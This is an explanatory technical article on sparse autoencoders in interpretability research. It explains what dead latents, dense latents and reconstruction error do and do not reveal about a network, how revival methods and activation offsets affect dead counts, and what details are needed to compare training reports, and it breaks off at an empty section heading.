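# What dead latents, dense latents and reconstruction error in sparse dictionaries say about the network

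## The numbers in a training report and what could produce them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can inspect. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers turns every token into an activation vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The SAE rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called the dictionary. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs.

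Every training run ends with statistics on how many of the dictionary's directions are never used, how many are used much of the time, and how much of the activations the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The researcher's choices affect these numbers, sometimes by more than any difference between networks. Many unused directions might mean that the network represents few things, and a persistent reconstruction error might mean that it represents some things in a form that a sum of directions cannot capture. Either inference could be right, but the researcher's choices could also have produced the same numbers.

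### Why researchers train sparse dictionaries

Single neurons work badly as units for analyzing a network, even though they are the obvious choice. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Knowing that one is active doesn't show which of several unrelated things the network has detected.

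One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a variable that the network represents, such as whether a passage is in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how this is possible. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store far more than $n$ features by giving each an almost perpendicular direction. The features then interfere with each other, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the other active features. This interference is rare when features are rarely active. In one of the paper's experiments, a toy network was trained to pass five features through two dimensions. When the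 features were often active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a still smaller case that can be worked by hand. Let two independent features each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and let the network store only their difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers $f_1$ from $h$ and $f_2$ from $-h$. It errs only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. It recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 99% at $p = 0.01$. The best linear readout recovers 50%, however rare the features are. The nonlinearity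 accounts for this difference, and an SAE's encoder also applies one after its linear map.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, every neuron responds to both features even though the directions do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe another way polysemantic neurons can arise. Suppose four mutually exclusive features each determine a different next token, and a single on-off neuron must help to predict it. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$; if it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis,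 and note that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. So the size of a dictionary, which the researcher picks before training, is not a count of the network's features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ dimensions, and let the dictionary have $n$ entries. Up to small differences in the bias terms, the SAE computes

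$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Each component $z_i$ of the vector $z$ is a latent, a hidden unit of the SAE. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction that triggers the latent, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction that it writes into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The latent fires on a token when $z_i > 0$. Many papers call latents "features", which blurs the line between what the SAE has learned and what the network represents. Training minimises

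$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

averaged over many tokens. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction; the second, where a design uses it, adds a cost for activity in the latents. Many recipes also include an auxiliary loss, or periodic resets, for latents that have stopped firing. The common designs differ mainly in the nonlinearity $\sigma$ and the penalty $S$.

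Bricken and colleagues use ReLU for $\sigma$ and the L1 norm for $S$, which is the sum of the latents' values. Counting active latents would be a more direct penalty, but the count changes in jumps, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The L1 norm has a slope, but it penalises the size of the values as well as their number, which causes a side effect called shrinkage. For one latent with a unit-length decoder direction and a true magnitude $a$ above $\lambda/2$, minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the SAE underestimates the latent whenever it fires. Training can also lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making latents smaller and their decoder directions longer. Researchers prevent this by fixing the decoder directions at unit length or by including their lengths in the penalty.

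TopK removes the L1 penalty and so avoids the shrinkage it causes. On each token the encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents in advance and trains on squared error alone. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used this design for a dictionary of 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. Whether a latent fires under TopK depends on the other latents' values, because a positive value is set to zero unless it is among the $k$ largest.

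JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. It keeps values above the threshold unchanged and sets values below it to zero, which filters out weak false alarms without shrinking the real signals. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained such SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents. A tiny shift in the threshold almost never changes that number on a single token, so the ordinary gradient is zero. But the average loss over all tokens changes smoothly with the threshold. Training therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which estimates the slope of the average loss from tokens whose values fall in a narrow window around $\theta_i$.

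*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes transcoders, which have the same form but are trained to predict the output of a network's MLP sublayer from its input. The MLP sublayer is the part of each layer that processes every token separately. A transcoder's statistics have the same names, but its error is measured against the sublayer's output.

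### The statistics, and an invented report

Researchers compute the statistics by running the trained dictionary over $N$ tokens, whose activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ have mean $\bar{x}$. The activation density $p_i$ of latent $i$ is the fraction of the tokens on which it fires. The table below is an invented report for a TopK dictionary with $n = 16{,}384$ latents and $k = 64$, evaluated on activations with $d = 1{,}024$ dimensions over 10 million tokens.

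| Statistic | Formula | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion factor | $n / d$ | 16 |
| L0, the average number of latents active per token | $\sum_i p_i$ | 64 |
| Dead latents | $\#\{i : p_i = 0\}$ | 3,277 (20%) |
| Dense latents | $\#\{i : p_i > 0.1\}$ | 41 (0.25%) |
| Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) | $\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2 \,/\, \sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2$ | 0.22 |
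| Spliced loss | prediction loss with $\hat{x}_t$ in place of $x_t$ | 2.95 (2.80 without splicing) |

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a dictionary that always returned the mean activation would score 1. Explained variance is one minus FVU, here 78%. The researcher measures spliced loss by putting the reconstructions back into the language model and recording how much worse it predicts the next token.

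The latents' densities add up to L0, so the 13,107 latents that fire have an average density of 64/13,107, or about 0.5%. A dense latent therefore fires at least twenty times as often as the average live one, and the 41 dense latents together make up, on average, at least four of the 64 active latents per token.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. All three had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance. Over 10 million tokens, roughly 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves about 12 million live latents in the largest SAE. Templeton and colleagues did not conclude that the layer holds that many features, and they expected that better training might reduce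 the number of dead latents.

### Four sources of every number

Any number in a training report can depend on the network's activations, the text corpus, the training method and the measuring convention. The corpus affects the dictionary only through the activations, so "the network's contribution" here means what its weights up to a given layer do to a given body of input.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares TopK SAEs trained with identical settings on different layers of ESM3, a protein model. Over 80% of latents were dead in early layers and under 20% in later ones. Since the network and training settings were the same, a difference that large has to come from the layers' activations.

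The corpus determines which activations occur and how often. A latent that responds only to Korean text will be dead in any evaluation on purely English text, even if the network handles Korean well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) kept the trained weights of Pythia, a family of open language models, but replaced the vector for each input token with fresh random noise. SAEs trained on the resulting activations often explained far less variance than SAEs trained on the model's activations for real text. The experiment shows that the input matters, but noise is too unlike language for the result to indicate how much swapping one ordinary corpus for another would change.

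Simon and colleagues give an example in which changing one step of the training method sharply reduced the share of dead latents. On AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, 98% of latents were dead before any training. When they first subtracted the mean activation from every vector, the figure fell below 5%.

The same dictionary can get different numbers under different conventions. Templeton and colleagues count a latent as dead if it does not fire for 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues follow them; Barez and colleagues suggest a firing rate below 0.01% as a possible criterion. A latent that fires on one token in 20,000 has a rate of 0.005%, so it is dead by the rate criterion, but it fires about 500 times in 10 million tokens, so it is alive by the other. Similarly, how good a spliced loss looks depends on the baseline. Gao and colleagues report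 that their GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2% on a scale where 0% is the loss after replacing the activations with zeros and 100% is the loss of the intact model. Yet with the dictionary's reconstructions spliced in, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. The score is high because zeroing the activations damages predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction does well by comparison.

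To find out what a statistic reflects, one can change one of the four sources and hold the other three fixed. Many published comparisons change more than one at once. Simon and colleagues open by reporting that identical SAEs had almost no dead latents on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and 72% on AlphaFold3. But GPT-2 processes text and AlphaFold3 processes molecular data, so both the network and the corpus changed. Their comparison of layers within one network, ESM3, is better evidence.

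The sources interact, so changing one shows that the number depends on it at the chosen settings of the other three, but not what share of the number it accounts for. On AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean removes most of the initial deaths, which suggests that the training method is responsible. But training without this subtraction works well on GPT-2, which suggests that the activations are responsible. The deaths occur when the activations have a large constant offset and the encoder starts without a correction for it.

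### Activation geometry and learned computation

If a statistic passes the test and does depend on the activations, we can safely say that it reflects activation geometry: the mean, variance, rank or shape of the cloud of activation vectors. It is a much stronger claim that the statistic reflects something the network has learned to compute, and writers often make that claim when they have only shown the first. For example, Simon and colleagues trace the high dead counts in ESM3 to a few dimensions whose values are large and nearly constant across all inputs. This offset is a real property of the network's activations and may have some function. But a value that hardly varies can carry little information about which protein the network is processing, and the dead count is not evidence of any function.

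The activations of a network with random weights have a geometry, but the network has learned nothing, so it can be used to test whether reconstruction statistics are evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues randomised the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix, and trained the same kind of SAE on the original and randomised versions. The reconstruction statistics were similar in many settings. One possible reason is that language is already sparse, with most words and topics absent from most passages, and that this sparsity carries through a random network to its activations. Heap and colleagues show in toy models that this could happen, but they don't establish that it explains their results. If a randomised network matches the original's explained variance, that explained variance is not evidence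 of learned computation, even if the SAE describes the activations accurately.

A gap between the trained and the random network would not be conclusive either, because part of it may come from the overall size of the weights. Heap and colleagues also tested Pythia at the start of training, and its statistics were further from the trained model's than those of the versions with redrawn weights. They suspect this is because weight size changes during training, whereas their redrawing preserved it.

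Evidence for learned computation has to come from measurements that a basic training report leaves out. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models this spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale. The weakest claim is that a feature is present in the activations. A stronger one is that features can replace the activations without changing the network's behaviour, and the strongest is that one can intervene on a feature and predict what follows. The spliced loss helps test the claim about replacement. Dead counts, densities and FVU are computed without changing the network, so they cannot show that it uses any direction in the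 dictionary.

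## Counting dead latents, and the methods that revive them

A researcher can never observe that a latent is permanently silent, only that it did not fire on the tokens in some sample. The number of dead latents therefore depends on how large the sample is. Suppose a latent fires on a fraction $f$ of all tokens, and the researcher draws $N$ tokens independently. The latent is silent on any one of them with probability $1-f$, and on all of them with probability

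$$(1-f)^N \approx e^{-fN}.$$

The table gives this probability for three firing rates and three sample sizes.

| True firing rate | 1 million tokens | 2 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 14% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

In a sample of 10 million tokens, a latent that fires on average once in ten million tokens looks dead 37% of the time, while one that fires once in a million almost never does. If a dictionary has 1,000 latents that each fire once in ten million tokens, about 905 of them will look dead after one million tokens, 368 after ten million, and probably none after 100 million, even though the dictionary hasn't changed.

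Rare latents look dead more often than the formula predicts because their firings cluster in real text. A latent that responds to an unusual surname may fire twenty times in one article and then not again for tens of millions of tokens. If its firings come in clusters of $b$ on average, the clusters occur at a rate of $f/b$, and the chance that it never fires in the sample rises to about $e^{-fN/b}$. For a latent that fires once per million tokens on average, in clusters of twenty, the chance of no firings in 10 million tokens is 61% instead of 0.005%. Drawing short passages from many documents reduces this effect. Gao and colleagues, for example, used passages of 64 tokens, so no passage could supply more than 64 firings. Shuffling the tokens after choosing the sample makes no difference, because the sample still contains the same firings.

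Published samples differ in size by a factor of ten or more. Templeton and colleagues test their finished dictionaries on 10 million tokens. The January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, uses a threshold of 2 million. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use 1 million samples in *SynthSAEBench*. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical search, counts a latent as dead if it fires on neither the training corpus nor the training queries, without setting a number. Its SAEs read one vector per text, so its sample size is measured in texts, which a reader can't convert into tokens.

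Gao and colleagues also use 10 million tokens, but they keep a running count during training and flag a latent whenever it has not fired for that long. In a long run, this can flag latents that still fire regularly. Their largest dictionary trained on 40 billion tokens, so a latent that fires once per million tokens on average would fire about 40,000 times. Each gap between firings has a 1 in 22,000 chance of exceeding 10 million tokens, so this latent would be flagged about twice during training, even though it would almost certainly count as alive at the end.

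### Latents that almost never fire

The sample size matters because many dictionaries contain latents that are neither clearly active nor completely silent. Bricken and colleagues plotted the activation densities of their latents on a logarithmic scale and often found two peaks. In one dictionary, the peaks were at about one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the upper peak were interpretable, and almost none in the lower one, which they named the ultralow density cluster. A latent at the centre of the lower peak has a 37% chance of being silent on 10 million tokens, so a dead count over that many tokens would label some latents in the cluster dead and others alive purely by chance.

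Bricken and colleagues thought the cluster was an artifact of training the SAE rather than a property of the language model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, came to a different view after repeating the experiment on another one-layer language model. In a comment published with their paper, Nanda reported that no latents were dead but that more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. More than half of this dictionary would therefore count as dead under the 0.01% firing-rate threshold that Barez and colleagues suggest, but none of it would under a rule that dead latents must never fire.

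Nanda found that the rare latents had almost the same encoder direction but different decoder directions. On one input, 95% of them fired. An SAE trained from another random seed had a cluster with the same encoder direction. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflected something true about the language model, but could not work out what it meant. When Nanda forced a new SAE to avoid the direction, its rare latents clustered around a different one.

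Templeton, Batson and Henighan proposed an explanation in the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They found that the shared direction puts almost all its weight on neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. They hypothesize that the rare latents never learned a useful decoder direction. Whenever such a latent fires, training pushes its value down, and its weights on most neurons shrink towards zero. The weakly active neurons, however, have a nearly constant, nonzero value after the SAE subtracts a bias before encoding. A weight of the opposite sign on these neurons lowers the latent's value on every token, just as a more negative bias would, so training pushes every failing latent in the same direction.

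This account also explains why the direction recurs across seeds, because the constant values come from the activations, which are the same in every run. If so, Nanda was right that the direction depends on the language model, but it reflects the typical level of some neurons rather than a feature. Frequently firing latents put similar weights on the same neurons, as one would expect if those weights act as a bias. Templeton, Batson and Henighan present this as a potential account and say they confirmed some of its implications on larger models. They conclude that the cluster results mostly from the L1 penalty, which suppresses latents before they find a useful direction.

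In real language models nobody knows the true features, so it is hard to tell a latent that has failed from one that tracks something very rare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions. They trained dictionaries of only 4,096 latents on these activations and counted dead latents over 1 million samples. Two designs, BatchTopK and its Matryoshka version, had many dead latents when L0 was low, despite an auxiliary loss meant to revive them. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between samples. The Matryoshka version, which did worse, also requires the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents to reconstruct the input on their own.

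These latents still fired occasionally, but much less often than the counting window required. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that training had settled into a poor local minimum, a solution that small changes to the weights cannot improve although better solutions exist. They do not test this separately, but the design of the benchmark supports it. The benchmark has four times as many features as the dictionary has latents, so the dictionary cannot have run out of features to represent. The latents also cannot be reliable detectors of rare features, because even the rarest feature is present in about one sample in 2,000, or roughly 500 times in the evaluation.

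SAE design affected the number of dead latents more than anything in the data did. On the same artificial activations, standard L1 SAEs had no problem with dead latents as long as the L1 penalty rose gradually at the start of training. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their active latents one at a time, never had any.

### Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK

A latent that never fires adds nothing to the reconstruction, so its encoder weights get no gradient from the ordinary loss. Researchers have developed three main ways to revive such latents.

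Bricken and colleagues used resampling. At intervals during training, they reset the encoder weights of each latent that had not fired for many steps to match a data point that the SAE was reconstructing badly, so the latent started out detecting similar inputs. The badly reconstructed point might contain a feature that the dictionary has missed, or it might just be an unusual activation vector. The timing of the last reset also affects the final count of dead latents, because a reset latent takes time to die again. When Gao and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs for comparison, they resampled four times per run.

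Jermyn and Templeton introduced ghost gradients in the January issue of *Circuits Updates*. The method adds an extra term to the loss, which the researcher computes as follows:

1. Run the SAE as usual and record the residual $e = x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation vector that it failed to reconstruct.
2. Run it again with only the dead latents, replacing the ReLU with an exponential function.
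3. Scale the output of the dead latents to half the length of the residual.
4. Measure the squared error between this output and the residual.
5. Rescale that error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error, and add it to the loss.

The exponential and its slope are always positive, so even a latent with a strongly negative input receives a gradient. Because the output is shorter than the residual, the gradient tends to make the latent more active. Training pushes a latent revived this way to represent whatever the live latents currently leave out. Jermyn and Templeton reported very few dead latents, often zero, using about twice as much compute. Without the method, more than half the latents in a very large SAE could die even with resampling.

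Anthropic later became less confident in ghost gradients. In February it reported a bug that had treated every latent as dead at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, so some of the benefit may have had little to do with reviving dead latents. Early tests on larger models also showed little difference. Anthropic wrote in the March issue of its *Circuits Updates* (2024) that several of its earlier improvements no longer helped meaningfully after other changes to training.

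Gao and colleagues developed AuxK, an auxiliary loss similar to ghost gradients but simpler. On each token it selects the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest values and uses them to reconstruct the residual:

$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z_{\text{dead}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2.$$

The vector $z_{\text{dead}}$ contains the values of the selected dead latents and zeros elsewhere. The usual settings are $k_{\text{aux}} = 512$ and $\alpha = 1/32$, and a latent is usually flagged as dead after 10 million tokens without activating. AuxK increases compute by only about 10%.

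Like ghost gradients, AuxK pushes dead latents towards the current residual, but it pushes them as a large group. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, the main SAE used 32 latents per token, while AuxK could use 512. A group that large can reduce the error even if none of its latents corresponds to a recognisable feature. The main loss can refine a latent once it starts firing again, but a count of live latents does not show whether it has been refined.

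Different versions of AuxK also revive different latents, so two training runs reported as using AuxK may have given different latents a chance to recover. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) points out that if the auxiliary step applies a ReLU, a latent with a negative value contributes zero and receives no gradient. Its version uses a leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative values. Simon and colleagues find that AuxK does little when a large constant offset in the activations keeps a latent permanently negative.

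### Why a low dead fraction says little about the network

All three methods use the reconstruction error, and every practical SAE leaves some, so they would have something to fit even if the activations were random noise. If few latents are dead after revival, the safest conclusion is that the revival worked.

*Explanations that Transfer* shows how much training choices can change the dead fraction when the activations stay the same. It reports on TopK dictionaries of 9,216 latents trained on text vectors from a Gemini model. With 64 active latents per text, 29% of the dictionary was dead on average over three seeds. Adding an auxiliary loss like AuxK reduced this to 0.4%. Without that loss, allowing more active latents also lowered the dead fraction, to 14% with 128 active latents and 4% with 256. The Gemini model was the same throughout, so using the dead fraction to measure how much the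 model represents would give a different answer for each training choice.

A researcher can design a sparse autoencoder to have no dead latents, whatever the activations contain. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) describes a method in which each latent fires on a set number of tokens in every batch, the ones where its value is highest.

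Ayonrinde also suspects that many revived latents remain underused. In SAEs released by Gao and colleagues, activation densities mostly follow a Zipf curve, in which density is roughly inversely proportional to a latent's rank, but the rarest latents fall well below the curve. Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is among the rarest 25% and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts. Such latents receive few updates, which may make them less useful and rarer still. AuxK acts only on latents that have been silent long enough to count as dead, so it misses dying ones, as does a count of dead latents. The 60% cutoff is a convention too, and a latent below the curve could simply track something rare.

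### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

In the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, the share of dead latents rose with width, from 2% to 35% and then 65%. The number of live latents also grew, from about 1 million to 2.7 million and then 11.7 million. We would expect that number to level off if the layer had run out of features, so the rising dead share alone is weak evidence that it had. But the growth in live latents doesn't show that each new one represents a new feature, since a wider dictionary can also divide one feature among several latents.

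Anthropic's own explanations concern training. The February note blamed the L1 penalty for suppressing latents too early. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that rare features are harder to learn because they have few training examples, which would affect wide dictionaries most if their extra latents have to find rarer features. The training budget may also have contributed. Templeton and colleagues found that, as computing power increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, so following that rule gives each latent in a wider dictionary less data to learn from. Some of the 65% may also have been working latents that fire less than once in 10 million tokens and so were counted as dead.

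Other results from the same period show how much the fraction of dead latents depends on the training recipe and the setting. In the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's team reported training dictionaries without resampling or ghost gradients and finding less than 1% of latents dead over 10 million samples. The team had stopped fixing the length of the decoder directions and instead included their length in the L1 penalty, started each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, and raised the penalty gradually over the first 5% of training. A month later, Templeton and colleagues, who followed this recipe on Claude 3 Sonnet, reported dead fractions of up to 65%. The recipe and the counting rule were almost the same, but the dictionaries were wider and the language model was different, so we can't tell from the two figures which change caused the increase.

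In a cleaner test, Gao and colleagues found that without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead in a GPT-2 dictionary of about 2 million. AuxK and parallel starting directions together accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents. With both, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their GPT-4 dictionary were dead. That dictionary was four times as wide as Anthropic's middle one but had a fifth of its dead fraction, so width alone does not determine the dead fraction.

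### What a comparison requires

To compare two reports that each give a dead fraction of 20%, a reader needs to know how many tokens the researchers used, whether they counted on a fresh sample after training or kept a running count, and whether "dead" means that a latent never fires or that it fires below some threshold rate. The reader also needs to know what text the sample contained and how many separate documents it came from, because ten million tokens from a few long books give a rare latent far fewer chances to fire than ten million tokens from a million web pages.

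The training details matter just as much, including the SAE design, the dictionary's width, its L0, the number of training tokens and the starting weights. If the researchers revived latents, they should name the method, its settings and when they last applied it. Without this information, readers can't rule out that a difference between 5% and 50% dead latents comes entirely from how the SAEs were trained.

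A histogram of activation densities is more useful than the dead fraction alone, because the reader can apply one threshold to both dictionaries and see whether many latents lie close to it. Like the count of dead latents, the histogram is limited by sample size. A sample of 10 million tokens cannot give a reliable density for a latent that fires only once or twice in it.

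## What a high dead fraction says about activation geometry

Almost no latents are dead in dictionaries trained on GPT-2, compared with 72% for AlphaFold3. Simon and colleagues attribute this difference to the mean of the activations. When the mean is large compared with the variation around it, most latents are dead before training starts, and training can take too long to revive them.

### How a constant offset leaves latents dead before training

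A latent's pre-activation is the value its encoder computes before the ReLU or TopK step. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation vector and $w_i$ the latent's encoder direction. With all biases at zero, the pre-activation on input $x$ is

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The shift, $w_i \cdot \mu$, is the same on every input, while the signal, $w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$, depends on the input. Suppose one dimension always has a value near 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on that dimension gets about +10 from it, and a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10. The other dimensions almost never add enough to change the sign, so the first latent fires on nearly every input and the second on almost none.

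Simon and colleagues define outlier severity as $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. From $\gamma$ they derive the share of latents that are dead at the start, when the encoder directions are random unit vectors. In $d$ dimensions, the dot product of such a vector with $\mu$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, which is the spread of the shifts across latents. A single latent's signal has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ across inputs.

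Over $N$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is 4.26. A latent whose shift lies below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ therefore never gets above zero. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ cancels, and the expected share of such latents is

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

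In a TopK dictionary, a latent must also rank among the $k$ largest of $n$ values on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that nearly the same $k$ latents come out on top every time. The bar then sits $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations up the distribution of shifts, which gives

$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

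At a severity of 15, with $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $C/\gamma$ is 0.28, so the fraction of latents that never get above zero is $\Phi(-0.28)$, or about 39%. For TopK, $t_k$ is 2.42, so the dead fraction is $\Phi(2.42 - 0.28)$, or about 98.4%, which leaves about 135 of the 8,192 latents alive. The dead latents include the 39% that never get above zero; the other 59% are positive on some inputs but never among the 64 largest. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a severity of about 15, and roughly 98% of latents were dead before training on both.

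| Severity $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never among the 64 largest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98.4% |
| 30 | 44% | 98.9% |
| Limit for very large $\gamma$ | 50% | 99.2% |

At a severity of 1, only one latent in 100,000 never gets above zero.

A larger evaluation sample barely reduces these counts. At severity 15, going from 10,000 inputs to a million lowers the share of latents that never get above zero from 40% to 38%. In Simon and colleagues' dictionaries, dead fractions levelled off at around 100,000 inputs. If a dead fraction keeps falling as the sample grows, some of the latents counted as dead probably just fire rarely.

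### How well severity predicts dead latents

Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 layers from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between severity and the share of latents dead at initialization was 0.82 when "dead" meant never getting above zero, and 0.89 when it meant never ranking among the $k$ largest. Layers with higher severity therefore tend to have more dead latents, but a rank correlation doesn't show that the predicted percentages are exact. The tests are not independent, because neighbouring layers of a model resemble each other, but the relationship also holds within model families.

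The formula overestimates the percentage of dead latents in some layers because it assumes a normally distributed signal. In one ESM3 layer, the largest of 100,000 signals was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution, so some latents predicted to be dead actually fire.

Measured severity also depends on whether the activations are normalized. Simon and colleagues first normalize each token's activation vector to put all tokens on the same scale. Multiplying a vector by a positive number does not change which latents have the largest values, but a few very long vectors can inflate the standard deviation and hide an offset. In DINOv3-7B, a vision model, normalizing raised the measured severity by a factor of up to 17. Without normalization, layers with higher severity seemed to have fewer dead latents.

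### Why training may not revive them

Training reports give the dead fraction at the end of training, so it depends on how many of these latents have recovered by then. Simon and colleagues tracked recovery on artificial activations, where they could set the severity directly. At severity 20, latents that had been positive but never among the $k$ largest came back within about 200,000 steps. Their weights received no gradient, but the values of the live latents fell during training, so a latent needed a smaller value to be among the $k$ largest. Latents that were negative on every input came back only as the SAE's bias moved towards the mean and cancelled the shift. These latents stayed dead when Simon and colleagues froze the bias.

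The bias moves slowly partly because its gradient does not scale with the input, which is huge in an outlier dimension. The gradients for encoder weights do, so the live latents learn to reconstruct the mean long before the bias does, leaving little error to push the bias further. At severity 20, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps when trained alone, but only 87% after a million steps of normal training. At severity 30 and above, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

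Recovery time also depends on the length of the mean vector, which the severity ratio leaves out. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 have the same severity and started with the same dead fraction, but AlphaFold3's mean is about 160 times as long. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3. Simon and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference in length. Their artificial data support this explanation, since a longer mean slowed the bias down when severity was fixed.

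The auxiliary loss AuxK helps by preventing further deaths. As the live latents' values fall, many positive latents drop below zero. AuxK gives a gradient to latents that are positive but not selected, which helps keep them above zero. It does not make the bias learn faster, and the version Simon and colleagues used gives no gradient to negative latents. At severities of 10 to 20, the deaths it prevents would otherwise make up a large part of the lasting total. At 30 and above, most of the latents that stay dead were dead from the start, and AuxK no longer prevents the later deaths either.

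### Removing the offset

If the offset causes these deaths, removing it should prevent them. Simon and colleagues removed it by starting the SAE's bias at the centre of the activations instead of at zero, which is equivalent to subtracting that centre from every input. On ESM3, the share of latents dead at initialization fell from 83% to near zero. After training on layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead without any remedy, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with mean-centering. On GPT-2 and Pythia, where severity is low, centering made little difference. This is good evidence that the offset causes the deaths, because only the starting value of one bias changed.

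The dead fraction also depends on which centre is subtracted from the activations. In layer 16 of ModernBERT, a language model, 55% of latents were dead at initialization without centring. Subtracting the mean raised this to 89%, because a few tokens with extremely long activation vectors pulled the mean away from the typical token. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, reduced it to zero.

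### When the variance lies in few directions

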